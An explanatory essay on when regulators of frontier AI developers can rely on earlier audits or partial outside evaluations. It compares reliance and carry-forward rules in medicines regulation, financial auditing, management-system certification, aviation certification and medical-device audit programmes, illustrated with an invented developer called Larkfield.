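# When Regulators Can Rely on Earlier Audits and Partial Outside Testing of AI Developers

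## What does it mean for a regulator to rely on someone else's findings?

Regulatory reliance means basing an official decision partly on someone else's assessment. A medicines agency in a small country may base its approval of a drug largely on a bigger agency's assessment, and a bank supervisor may use the work of a bank's own auditors. The practice is decades old. The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced a scheme in 1969 that gives participating countries assurance about the quality of medicines traded across borders, and European Union members have had a procedure for recognising each other's drug approvals since 1995.

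Governments are in a similar position when they want to oversee developers of the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Much evidence already exists about what these models can do and how carefully their developers handle them. But the developers produced most of it, and outside groups produced much of the rest on terms the developers helped set. A regulator has to work out how much of this evidence it can use and what it must still examine itself.

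### The four parties and the framework

The developer trains the model and holds nearly all the information about it. An outside evaluator or auditor examines some of that information. The regulator has legal powers over the developer and must answer for how it uses them. The public lives with the consequences and knows only what the other three publish.

Outside evaluators are in a weaker position than the word "auditor" suggests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers who grant access to non-public information usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can also substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what is published.

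Much of what an outsider might check starts from a frontier AI framework, a document in which a developer sets out how it will test its models for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, and what it will do about the risks it finds. The promised measures include information security, deployment safeguards and internal accountability, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and studies their risks. Companies began publishing these frameworks voluntarily in September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish them.

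The frameworks have become more complete since then, but they vary in how much they commit developers to do. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five large developers had published and updated their frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

### Three questions an outsider can answer

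An evaluation is a test or analysis of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing. The British AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, evaluate models before release. Brundage and colleagues report that these evaluations have found safety problems that developers then fixed before releasing the models.

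A compliance audit checks whether a developer has followed the rules that apply to it or its own framework. The European Union's Digital Services Act, for example, requires independent compliance audits of certain online platforms and search engines. According to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic and the Emirati AI company G42 have promised to commission outside checks on whether they follow their frameworks. The paper calls voluntary checks "reviews" and keeps "audit" for the usually more formal checks against legal duties. "Compliance audit" can cover both, because the auditor has the same question to answer in each case.

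An adequacy assessment is a judgment of whether the framework and safeguards would reduce risk enough if the developer followed them perfectly. Few outsiders have attempted one. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* comes close. Anthropic had argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any of its weaker models, automating research and development. METR reviewed the argument, along with non-public material from Anthropic, and found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. METR was assessing the argument for safety rather than Anthropic's compliance with its own procedures.

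A regulator can go badly wrong by taking the answer to one of these questions as the answer to another. For example, a developer could easily pass a compliance audit against a framework with no numerical thresholds, because the framework contains little that anyone could breach. The clean result would show almost nothing about danger. Similarly, an evaluation finding that a model cannot do something dangerous doesn't show whether the developer would notice if the next model could. It is also notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessors intend, according to *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an explainer from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an advocacy group in Washington.

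### Reliance, recognition and full review

Medical regulators have the most developed vocabulary for using other people's work. WHO's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021), the standard text, defines reliance as the act by which a regulator "takes into account and gives significant weight to assessments performed by another" regulator or trusted institution, or to other authoritative information, in reaching its own decision. People tend to forget the second half of the definition, under which the relying regulator "remains independent, responsible and accountable for the decisions taken".

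Recognition goes further than ordinary reliance, because the regulator accepts another body's decision as sufficient and does not assess the matter again. WHO treats recognition as a special, more formal kind of reliance, which usually needs binding legal provisions and should rest on evidence that the other body's requirements satisfy the regulator's own. It is still useful to keep the two terms separate, because a regulator that relies on a finding has weighed its substance, which recognition does not require.

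At the other end, in a full review, the regulator or someone acting for it uses current evidence to examine every matter the decision depends on.

The *Playbook for Medical Device Regulatory Reliance Programs* (2026), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national authorities, gives working examples. Singapore's regulator practises reliance by offering a shortened review for devices that certain foreign authorities have already approved. The manufacturer must prove that approval and supply summarised technical documents, and the device's intended use must be essentially the same as that of the approved version. The Singaporean officials can ask for more, and they make the final decision. Britain accepts some Australian certificates for Australian manufacturers without further review, which is recognition rather than reliance.

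Between these points there is a ladder. For the approval of a medicine, WHO sets out four approaches that demand progressively more of the relying regulator:

1. Check that the product is the same one the other authority assessed.
2. Confirm also that the other authority's conclusions apply locally, given differences in, for instance, climate, patients or the other drugs they take.
3. Carry out a shortened assessment of the data, using the other authority's reports.
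4. Assess the product jointly with other regulators.

All four should include a check for sameness. WHO defines this strictly, requiring the same composition, strength, manufacturing process, suppliers of active ingredients, and intended use. If the product differs, the earlier assessment covered a different product, and someone has to work out how much the difference matters.

A regulator that must answer for a decision needs to know enough about a borrowed finding to be able to reject it, and needs the power to ask for more. WHO says explicitly that reliance is not a way for an agency to outsource its authority.

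An AI regulator should be cautious about adopting these rules wholesale, because WHO wrote them mainly with one public authority relying on another in mind. A foreign medicines agency has usually seen a complete application and had the power to refuse approval, whereas an AI evaluator under contract to a developer has often seen only part of the evidence and has no such power. WHO's phrase "any other authoritative information" is broad enough to include the evaluator's findings, but that does not make them equivalent to a regulator's.

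### How old, how broad, and whose?

Suppose an invented developer, Larkfield, sells access to a model called Larkfield 4. It is December, and a regulator must decide whether Larkfield is controlling the model's catastrophic risks well enough to go on selling it. The file holds these documents:

- A January report in which a government testing institute, with deep access, found that Larkfield 4 gave no useful help with biological weapons.
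- A November report from a nonprofit evaluator, which spent two weeks trying to get the model to assist in cyberattacks, using the same interface as Larkfield's customers.
- A long November report by Larkfield's own staff, which covers every risk named in the company's framework and rates them all as low.

The institute's January report may have been entirely right when it was written, but Larkfield has since trained the model further and connected it to scientific software, and nobody at the institute has looked again. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks". They distinguish slow-moving matters, such as a company's governance and safety culture, from fast-moving ones, such as how the model behaves through its programming interface. If the institute had also recorded that Larkfield's head of safety can block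 a release, the regulator could probably confirm in an afternoon that this was still true. Other professions have worked out strict, detailed conditions for relying on an earlier finding in this way.

The November cyber test is recent and independent, but narrow. It covered one risk and one way of reaching the model. It left out the more capable model that Larkfield's engineers use internally, and the chance that someone steals Larkfield 4. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to treat one part, examined in isolation, as enough to judge the whole. That mistake is easy to make here because Larkfield can truthfully advertise that its model has been independently tested.

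Larkfield's own report is as recent as the cyber test and covers more than either of the other documents, but its weakness is that Larkfield wrote it. According to Brundage and colleagues, self-evaluation has two separate problems. A developer's staff may fail to foresee some external risks of their own system, or may talk each other out of their doubts. They also work for a company that wants to release the system. Better training might help with the first problem, but it would not change the company's incentive.

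Evaluators vary in how independent they are of the developer. Larkfield's own staff are the least independent, and a government institute is the most. In between are evaluators whom Larkfield pays, and evaluators whom someone else pays but to whom Larkfield can deny access. Governments have so far mostly accepted self-assessment by developers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 136 provisions, of which ninety provide for self-assessment and only thirty allow assessment by an independent third party. Some provisions allow either and are counted in both groups.

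The three documents do not amount to a full review of Larkfield 4. The regulator has no current, independent finding on biological weapons, only an old independent finding and a current one written by Larkfield, so it should focus its own work there first.

### Why regulators rely on others, and how far each reason goes

The most obvious reason is a shortage of staff. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models, has more than 140 staff, of whom just over 40 work in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Politis's *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the compliance and safety units have 71 people combined, with about 40 more posts to come during 2027. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a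 recommendation by the research group Pour Demain for at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

A shortage explains why a regulator looks for outside help, but it is no evidence that the help is good. WHO insists that reliance does not remove the need for a capable local authority, and that using someone else's assessment properly usually takes senior, expert staff. If nobody at the regulator can tell a good evaluation from a bad one, the outside evaluator is in effect making the decision.

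Regulators also want to avoid doing the same work twice. IMDRF describes the Medical Device Single Audit Program, in which one audit of a manufacturer can meet the relevant requirements of several countries. The participating regulators assess the auditing organisations every year. WHO applies similar reasoning to diagnostic tests that a strict regulator has already approved. *Scene Setting* (Sillo, 2024), a presentation by a WHO official, explains that WHO compares the two versions of the test, including the manufacturing site and key suppliers, and shortens its assessment only if it finds no substantial differences.

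Reliance saves work only where someone has already done the assessment. In one of IMDRF's hypothetical cases, Regulator A wants to rely on Regulator B, then learns that B exempts low-risk devices from registration. A therefore relies on B only for the moderate- and high-risk devices that B assesses. Similarly, if nobody independent has tested Larkfield 4 for biological risks since January, a new test would not duplicate any independent work done since then. Some deliberate repetition can also be useful in AI, because when the measuring instruments are as unreliable as CDT describes, a second team that repeats a test may catch the first team's error.

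Secrecy is another reason to rely on someone else's findings. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes in its survey of earlier research that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form. Some of what they withhold is sensitive for good reason, but a trusted evaluator can examine it and publish a conclusion. METR did this in November 2026, when it reported on the pace of AI development inside Anthropic after seeing internal data and interviewing staff. Anthropic redacted a good deal. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as saying that the redactions included some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check, in a statement carried by ETV Bharat in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI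 Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster.

McCandlish's argument is a reasonable one for keeping details from competitors, and therefore from the public, but a poor one for keeping them from a regulator. Medicines agencies exchange unredacted reports under confidentiality agreements and over secure channels, and WHO asks manufacturers to share complete, unredacted information with the agencies that rely on such reports. A regulator that sees only the public version of an AI evaluation cannot check the reasoning and has to trust the evaluator's reputation.

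AI developers release new models quickly, so a full review that takes many months may describe a model that its developer has already replaced. This gives a regulator good reason to start from existing findings, but those findings also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's risk report is dated February 2026, and METR (2026) published its review of the report in May. The review covers Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models, so it cannot settle the same question for a stronger model. Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit finding should state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when they no longer do. WHO expects reliance to shorten approval times, but it also wants the timetable to give the relying authority enough time to review the other authority's assessment properly.

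## When may an earlier finding be carried forward?

Carrying a finding forward means using it, after an earlier audit or evaluation, as evidence about the present. Financial auditors have the most exact rules for this, since they return to the same companies every year and want to avoid repeating all of last year's work. Medical device regulators, certification bodies and aviation authorities also have rules. These rules vary a good deal in detail, but an AI regulator can draw a usable set of conditions from them.

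### At least once in every third audit

A company's auditor usually tests some of the company's controls, the procedures that prevent or catch errors in its accounts. If the controls work, the auditor can check fewer individual transactions. International Standard on Auditing 330 (ISA 330) sets out when an auditor can use a control test from a previous year. Britain applies it through the Financial Reporting Council's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 330* (2022).

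The auditor must first find out whether the control has changed significantly since the last test. This requires asking the company's managers and also either watching the control working or inspecting records of it. If a change affects the relevance of the old result, the auditor must test the control in the current audit. Otherwise, the auditor must retest it at least every third audit. The auditor must also test some controls every year, which rules out testing everything in one year and nothing in the next two.

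These allowances do not cover controls over a significant risk, which is a risk of misstatement that the auditor has judged especially high. For example, managers under pressure to meet an earnings target might record sales too early. An auditor who wants to rely on the controls against this must test them in the current period, even if they worked well last year.

Suppose an invented furniture wholesaler has accounting software that blocks payment of an invoice unless it matches an order and a delivery record. A clerk investigates the blocked invoices. The auditor might treat this control as follows:

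1. In 2024 the auditor submits some mismatched invoices to see whether the software blocks them, and checks what the clerk did about a sample of real ones. Everything works.
2. In 2025 the auditor asks about changes, reads the software's change log and watches the clerk for a morning. The software can now produce an extra report, but it matches invoices exactly as before. The auditor carries the 2024 result forward, records the reasons, and spends the time testing other controls.
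3. In 2026 the auditor checks for changes again. If there are none that matter, the 2024 result can stand for one more year. If the wholesaler has altered how the software calculates a match, the auditor must test the control now.
4. In 2027 the auditor must test the control even if nobody has touched it since 2024.

The changes in this example follow the Financial Reporting Council's illustrations. A new report from the system probably leaves the old evidence relevant, but a change in how the system accumulates or calculates data does not.

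Three audits is a maximum. The auditor should retest sooner, or refuse to use old evidence at all, if the company monitors its controls badly, if a control depends heavily on people, or if the relevant staff have changed. If an inexperienced clerk took over in 2025, the auditor might well retest that year. The auditor must also consider whether changed circumstances have made an unchanged control risky. If the wholesaler started buying from abroad in several currencies, the old matching rule could let bad invoices through.

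Old checks of accounts are much less useful than old tests of controls. The Financial Reporting Council warns that in most cases these checks of accounts provide "little or no audit evidence for the current period". For example, an auditor cannot work out what customers owe now from what they owed last December. One exception is a legal opinion from an earlier audit on a financial structure that has not changed since.

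Auditors also never rely on an old control test alone for anything material. Whatever the state of the controls, they must do some direct checking of every material class of transactions and every material balance. In August, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB, 2026), which writes ISA 330, published a draft revision for consultation. According to *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (AUASB, 2026), a consultation paper from Australia's auditing standards board, the draft would drop this requirement. Auditors could then respond to a risk with control tests alone in narrow circumstances, but never for a significant risk. The draft also confirms that evidence from a previous period can be appropriate. Comments close on 15 December 2026, and the new rules would apply only from about eighteen months after their approval. If they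 are approved, a mistake in an old control test could do more damage, because there would be fewer direct checks to catch its effects.

### Why stable software can earn longer reliance

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States, has stricter rules than ISA 330 for controls that people operate. Auditors need fresh evidence on these controls every year, because people get careless or distracted and a control can stop working even if nothing else about the company has changed. For fully automated controls, however, the PCAOB's *AS 2201* permits a shortcut called benchmarking.

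The auditor tests the automated control once to establish a baseline. In later years, the auditor can conclude that the control still works without repeating the test, on two conditions. First, the auditor must verify that the control has not changed since the baseline. Second, the company must have effective general controls over who can change its programs, who can access them and how its computers run. The auditor must test these general controls every year, because they would prevent or reveal a change to the automated control.

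Benchmarking therefore works best where a change would be easy to detect. The PCAOB favours it for applications that rarely change, controls that the auditor can match to a particular program, and companies with reliable records of when they compiled each program. Purchased software is especially suitable if the vendor does not let customers access the source code. Controls performed by people have no comparable record of changes, which is roughly why they need testing every year.

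Even so, unchanged code can start producing wrong results. A program that calculates interest may depend on a table of rates, and someone can corrupt the table without touching the program. The PCAOB also gives the example of a control designed on the assumption that a file will contain only positive amounts. The control stops being effective when the business begins posting credits to the account.

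The auditor must eventually establish a new baseline, but the PCAOB sets no fixed period. The timing depends on factors such as the strength of the company's software controls and the consequences of an error. The consultancy Protiviti (2022) wrote that three years is generally considered appropriate. It added that some automated controls, typically those in high-risk areas such as revenue, cannot be benchmarked at all.

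All of this assumes that software does the same thing every time. ISA 330 likewise says auditors can expect an automated control to function consistently unless someone changes the application or its data. The AUASB notes that the draft revision of the standard has new guidance on how emerging technologies might affect that consistency. An AI model can give different answers to the same request, so knowing that nobody has altered it is weaker evidence about its behaviour than it would be for a program that matches invoices.

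The American standard also covers a situation closer to a regulator's, in which someone else made the earlier finding. Companies often hand work such as payroll to an outside firm, and that firm's own auditor reports on its controls. If the tests in that report ended long before the date that matters, the company's auditor must ask whether managers have noticed changes at the outside firm, such as new staff, altered reports or processing errors. The need for fresh evidence grows with the time elapsed, the importance of the service, any known errors and the significance of any changes. The PCAOB also requires the company's auditor to ask about the other auditor's reputation, competence and independence. The company's auditor should not refer to the other auditor's report when giving an opinion, so that it is clear who is responsible for the opinion.

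### Is it still the same product?

Device regulators put more weight on whether the product is the same than on how old the finding is. Like WHO, IMDRF wants regulators to check for sameness, and to ask for a justification of any differences. Its reliance playbook suggests Brazil's definition of an "essentially identical" device as a starting point. Under that definition, the essential characteristics of the two devices must be identical, including:

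- technical specifications, which cover composition and physical, chemical, mechanical, electrical and biological properties
- indications and intended use
- manufacturer and manufacturing process
- results of safety and performance studies

A device can fail this test of sameness because a different company made it, even if a surgeon couldn't tell the two devices apart. In Brazil, the applicant must declare that the device qualifies and supply the foreign approval, which must identify the device, its intended use, its manufacturer and its instructions. It makes sense to put this burden on the applicant, who knows what has changed, and on an AI developer for the same reason.

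A regulator also has to track what happens to a device after the foreign approval. IMDRF advises regulators to decide in advance how they will learn of recalls, withdrawals and design changes, and suggests that they may require manufacturers to notify them. They should also decide whether a device withdrawn from the other authority's market remains eligible for the shorter route, and whether the reason for the withdrawal matters. A withdrawal because the device injured patients casts doubt on the original assessment, while one because of poor sales does not.

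IMDRF also tells regulators to specify whether the earlier decision must have come from a full review. Suppose Regulator B approves a device after a quick look at Regulator A's assessment, and Regulator C then relies on B. C appears to have the support of two authorities, but only A has examined the device properly.

The other authority's standards can change too. In one of IMDRF's hypothetical cases, Regulator A accepts Regulator B's emergency authorisations but collects manufacturing information itself, because B does not ask for it. Two years later B starts asking for it, so A reviews the new rules and stops collecting the information. This change made reliance easier, but B could instead have relaxed its requirements, which would have been even more important for A to know.

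### Certificates that expire and aircraft approvals that do not

ISO/IEC 17021-1 is the international standard for bodies that certify companies' management systems, such as those for quality or information security. Its 2015 edition sets a three-year certification cycle. The certification body carries out a two-stage initial audit, a surveillance audit at least once a calendar year, and a recertification audit before the certificate expires. Surveillance audits need not cover the whole system, but auditors look at matters such as complaints, the company's internal audits, its response to earlier faults, and any changes. The recertification audit covers the whole system.

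The company must also tell the certification body promptly about major changes, such as new owners, sites or processes, and the body can then audit the company at short notice. If a certificate expires, the body can restore it within six months by finishing the outstanding recertification work. After that, the body must repeat at least the second stage of the initial audit.

Aviation authorities approve an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate, which normally has no expiry date. If the manufacturer later changes the design, the US changed product rule, 14 CFR 21.101, determines which version of the safety requirements applies. By default, the change and the areas it affects must meet the requirements in force when the manufacturer applies for approval of the change. The manufacturer can generally use older requirements if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) finds the change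 is not significant. It can also do so for parts the change does not affect, and where meeting the newer requirements would be impractical or add little to safety.

A change automatically counts as significant if the aircraft does not keep its general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. The FAA must consider the change together with earlier relevant design changes, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to avoid this classification by splitting a large redesign into smaller steps. If a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate almost the entire design, a separate rule, 14 CFR 21.19, requires a new type certificate.

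Suppose a manufacturer adds a large cargo door to an old airliner design, and the FAA finds the change significant. The door and the structure around it must meet current requirements, but the cockpit windows can keep their old approval if the door doesn't affect them. This approach could be useful to an AI regulator because it allows part of an old audit to remain valid when another part has lapsed. But it depends on knowing which parts a change affects, which is much harder to work out for a further round of training than for a cargo door.

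### Six conditions for carrying a finding forward

No single rulebook contains all of the following conditions, and some fields are lax about one or another, but together the fields support the list fairly well.

1. **Same object.** The finding must concern the thing now under decision, including its intended use and how its maker produces it. A similar name or appearance is not enough.
2. **Same standard.** The earlier assessor must have asked the question that the regulator now has to answer, and applied requirements at least as demanding. If there is a gap, the regulator can sometimes fill it by asking for the missing information.
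3. **No material change.** Someone must have checked, using more than the company's word. The check has to include the surroundings, because a safeguard can fail when its circumstances change and it does not.
4. **Limited age.** There should be a date after which the regulator wants a new test even if it knows of no change.
5. **Access to the underlying evidence.** The regulator needs to see what the assessor tested and what the results were. The PCAOB treats a report that describes an outside firm's controls, but includes no tests of them, as no evidence that the controls work.
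6. **No contrary information.** Incidents, complaints, recalls and later test results can all undermine an old finding.

A year without a known incident does not show that an old finding about an AI developer's safeguards still holds. Similarly, in financial audits, the Financial Reporting Council treats a material error found by an auditor as a strong sign that the controls are seriously deficient, but does not treat the absence of such findings as evidence that the controls work.

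Larkfield's January report on biological weapons fails the condition on material change because the model has been trained further since then, but the regulator could still use it to decide which tests to repeat. The finding about the head of safety's power to block a release might meet all six conditions.

### Where the fields disagree

The fields disagree most obviously about age.

| Field | Longest gap before a new full test | What happens in between |
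|---|---|---|
| Financial audit under ISA 330 | Every third audit, but no gap for significant risks | A check for changes in every audit |
| American audit of automated controls | No fixed limit, though three years is common | Continued tests of general software controls, and a check that the program is unchanged |
| Management system certification | Three years | A partial audit every year |
| Medical device reliance | No common limit | Monitoring of design changes, recalls and withdrawals |
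| Aircraft type certification | No fixed limit | A review when the manufacturer changes the design, and orders to correct unsafe conditions |

One explanation for the pattern is that some companies can make changes without telling anyone more easily than others. An aircraft manufacturer needs approval to alter a certified design, so the authority can expect to hear about changes. A wholesaler can reorganise its accounts department and tell its auditor months later. AI developers are much closer to the wholesaler, because they can generally update a model without anyone's permission. Regulators should therefore want age limits for AI findings, at least until they have a reliable way of learning about changes.

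Aviation is also unusual in allowing old standards to remain in use. The argument is that redesigning parts with a good safety record costs a lot and may achieve little. But keeping old standards also gives manufacturers a reason to go on modifying old designs instead of starting new ones. The case for old standards is weaker in AI, because few safeguards have a record comparable to that of an airliner's parts. The methods for testing them are also still immature, so a model that passed last year's test may have passed because the test was bad.

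For AI, the most important difference between auditing and aviation is in how they treat serious risks. Under ISA 330, auditors may not carry forward tests of controls over significant risks, while an aviation authority may rely for decades on a finding about a part that keeps an aircraft in the air. Aviation authorities can do this because they control design changes tightly and have evidence from a great many flights. An AI regulator has neither advantage with catastrophic misuse, so it would do better to follow the auditors and require current tests of the safeguards against a model's most serious risks.

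### Are fixed intervals arbitrary?

A three-year limit on relying on a control's last test is arbitrary. Retesting may waste money if the auditor has good evidence that the control hasn't changed, and three years is far too long to wait if the control broke after three months. On this view, the PCAOB's rule is better because it requires the auditor to set the date based on the actual risks.

The objection is right about the three-year figure. ISA 330 and ISO/IEC 17021-1 both use it, although an invoice check has little in common with a company's whole quality system, and neither standard gives a calculation to justify it. American practitioners also settled on three years without a rule requiring it, which suggests that the figure is mostly a convention.

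There are still reasons to limit how long a finding can be carried forward. Checks for changes are imperfect, because logs have gaps and people do not always notice that they have become careless. The original test may also have been wrong. If the auditor's sample of invoices happened to miss a fault, checking for changes each year will not reveal it. Only a new test gives the auditor another chance to catch it. A fixed date for retesting also prevents a company that dislikes being tested from arguing each year that this is a bad time.

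Fixed dates let a company prepare for the test. Testing some controls every year and auditing at short notice both reduce this problem. A worse danger is that people wrongly assume the limit guarantees that a finding from 2024 is good until 2027. ISA 330 requires the auditor to check for changes in every audit, and the limit matters only if those checks find nothing.

An AI regulator could keep that order while choosing much shorter limits, above all for findings about how a model behaves.

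## When may partial outside testing replace full review?

A partial test by an outsider can replace a regulator's own work on whatever the test covered, but not a full review by itself, because somebody still has to examine everything else. Financial auditors often face this problem. The auditor who signs the opinion on a multinational's accounts has not personally counted the stock in every warehouse, and must decide whose counts to accept.

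### Using the company's own auditors

Many companies employ internal auditors, who check the company's controls and report problems to its managers or board. The external auditor, who gives the public opinion on the accounts, can use some of this work instead of repeating it. IAASB's *ISA 610 (Revised 2013), Using the Work of Internal Auditors* (2013) allows this only if the internal auditors pass three tests:

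- They are objective. It helps if they report to the board, have no operational duties, and can share their findings freely with the external auditor.
- They are competent, with enough staff, training and knowledge of the business.
- They work in a systematic and disciplined way, with documented procedures and quality control.

If internal auditors fail any one of these criteria, the external auditor can't use their work at all. Skill does not make up for a lack of objectivity, or the other way round. Bank supervisors ask similar questions about banks' internal auditors.

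Even when internal auditors pass the tests, the external auditor must do more of the work directly as the risk of a serious error rises and as the work involves more judgment. For example, an internal auditor working under the external auditor's supervision could check that a company has sorted its unpaid invoices correctly by age. But the external auditor has to decide how much of the money customers owe will never arrive, because that takes judgment. For significant risks, external auditors can use internal auditors' work only on procedures that involve limited judgment.

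The American rules are similar. PCAOB's *The Auditor's Consideration of the Internal Audit Function*, an archived version of the standard now called AS 2605, requires external auditors to do their own tests of material amounts where the risk is high or the evidence is open to interpretation, regardless of the internal auditors' work. For smaller amounts with low risk and little subjectivity, such as whether prepaid assets exist, the archived version let the external auditor decide that no direct test was necessary.

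The external auditor must also repeat some of the internal auditors' work, which IAASB calls reperformance. The auditor can re-examine the same invoices or examine similar ones. Reperformance need not cover every area, and external auditors are more likely to focus it where the risk is high or the internal auditors used a lot of judgment. IAASB considers it more persuasive than interviewing the internal auditors, watching them work or reading their files.

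The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, thinks the American standard is out of date. In *IIA Comments in Response to the Request for Public Comment* (2026), it asks the PCAOB to have external auditors judge internal auditors against the IIA's professional standards, and to let them use outside quality reviews in that judgment. It argues that this would make decisions more predictable and reduce duplicated work. The IIA has an obvious interest, since it also wants the PCAOB to treat its certification as a sign of competence. But it accepts that "reliance is not delegation" and that the external auditor remains solely responsible for the opinion.

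The IIA is probably right that common criteria would help. An AI regulator could likewise save time by approving evaluators in advance instead of vetting the evaluator each time a report arrives. But approval would only show that an evaluator generally does good work, so the regulator would still need to repeat some tests to check whether a particular report was right.

### Adding up the work of several auditors

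In a large group of companies, one auditor, the group auditor, gives the opinion on the combined accounts, while others, called component auditors, often examine the subsidiaries. The IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 600 (Revised)* (2022) governs how the group auditor uses the component auditors' work.

The main danger is aggregation risk, the probability that undetected or uncorrected errors add up to an amount that matters. Suppose an error of €10 million or more would mislead readers of a group's accounts, and the auditors of three subsidiaries each miss an overstatement of €4 million. Each error is too small to matter alone, but they total €12 million. The group auditor must therefore plan the work on each subsidiary using a lower error threshold than the one for the whole group.

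Component auditors must be competent, have enough time and meet the independence rules that apply to the group audit. If they break the independence rules, the group auditor must get the evidence without them. Component auditors must also report which financial information they examined, whether they did the work the group auditor requested, and any signs of management bias.

However good these reports are, some jobs remain with the group auditor:

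- checking that the group accounts include every company they should
- confirming that the figures a component auditor examined are the ones that went into the group accounts
- taking responsibility for testing the process that combines the figures, where new errors can appear

The equivalent jobs are easy to neglect in AI oversight, because an evaluator hired to test one safeguard has no reason to ask whether anyone is testing the others.

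If the company's managers impose restrictions that prevent the group auditor from getting enough evidence, and the gap is serious enough to prevent an opinion on the group's accounts, the auditor must refuse the job or withdraw. If the law allows neither, the auditor must do whatever work is possible and then decline to give an opinion.

### How a report marks its edges

When a firm handles work such as payroll for other companies, one report by the firm's auditor can serve the auditors of all its customers. In the United States this is called a System and Organization Controls (SOC) report, and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets its standards. A Type 1 report covers the design of the firm's controls on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, and describes the auditor's tests and their results.

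Suppose the furniture wholesaler from the earlier example pays its staff through a payroll firm, which rents computers in another company's data centre. The payroll firm has a Type 2 report covering January to September, and the wholesaler's financial year ends in December.

The payroll firm can deal with the data centre in two ways. Under the carve-out method, the report describes what the data centre does but leaves out its controls, so the auditor does not test, for example, who can enter the server room. Under the inclusive method, the report covers the data centre's relevant controls too, and the auditor tests them. The inclusive method is more useful to the wholesaler but harder to arrange, because the data centre has to cooperate. Under a carve-out, the wholesaler's auditor may need to look for a separate report on the data centre.

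The report also lists controls that the payroll firm expects its customers to operate. For example, the firm might assume that the wholesaler will tell it promptly when an employee leaves. If the wholesaler forgets, the firm will keep paying the former employee even if all of its own controls work. The wholesaler's auditor therefore has to test whether the wholesaler is operating the controls expected of it.

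For October to December, the payroll firm may supply a bridge letter, also called a gap letter, stating whether its controls have changed materially since the report. This is useful, but the firm's managers write it and no auditor has tested its claims. Bridge letters normally cover only a few months.

Similarly, when an audit covers only part of a medical device manufacturer's system, the IMDRF guidance *Medical device regulatory audit reports* requires auditors to record in detail what they audited and to identify what was outside the audit's scope.

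An AI evaluator could copy these conventions fairly easily. It might carve out the cloud company whose computers run the model from a report on Larkfield's security, and state in a report on Larkfield's safeguards that it assumes business customers check who their users are. A regulator could then ask the cloud company for evidence, or find out whether customers do the checks. If the reports didn't list these exclusions and assumptions, the regulator might not notice that anything was missing.

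### One factory audit for several regulators

The Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) lets one audit of a manufacturer serve several countries. Its five full members are Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. An approved private organisation audits the manufacturer's quality management system, which is its procedures for designing, making and monitoring devices. The auditors follow a public manual that sets tasks for each process and links them to an international standard and to each country's rules. Ishibashi (2026), in *Using MDSAP in reliance*, counted fifteen organisations able to do these audits and more than 7,000 participating sites.

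The regulators assess the auditing organisations jointly. Thiago Cunha of Brazil's regulator said at the same workshop as Ishibashi that an initial assessment includes a review of documents, a visit to the organisation and three audits during which officials watch its auditors. The IAASB considers observation weaker evidence than reperformance, and most people work more carefully when an official is in the room. But officials can at least see what questions the auditors ask, which they couldn't learn from a certificate.

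For the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), an MDSAP report can replace a routine inspection. FDA's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)* states that the agency "may continue to accept" the reports for this purpose, so it is not bound to do so. The FDA keeps several kinds of inspection for itself. Mafnas, in *FDA's Utilization of MDSAP Audits*, lists these exclusions:

- inspections for cause, which respond to a specific concern
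- follow-up after enforcement action
- inspections connected with the approval of a particular device
- checks under the rules on radiation from electronic products

The FDA also reviews the audit reports itself, and can respond to one by sending its own investigators.

The boundary has some exceptions. According to Kimberly Lewandowski-Walker of the FDA, the agency can use an MDSAP audit to close some warning letters about general manufacturing faults, such as having no procedure for handling complaints. This seems reasonable, because an auditor can easily check whether the company now has one. The FDA can also ask the auditing organisation to follow up specific points in a whistleblower's complaint. That is riskier, because the organisation may have missed the problem at its last audit and would be embarrassed to find it now. Hogan Lovells' *FDA updates compliance program inspection manual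 for the QMSR age* confirms that the current inspection programme still allows the FDA to carry out its own inspections in response to specific concerns.

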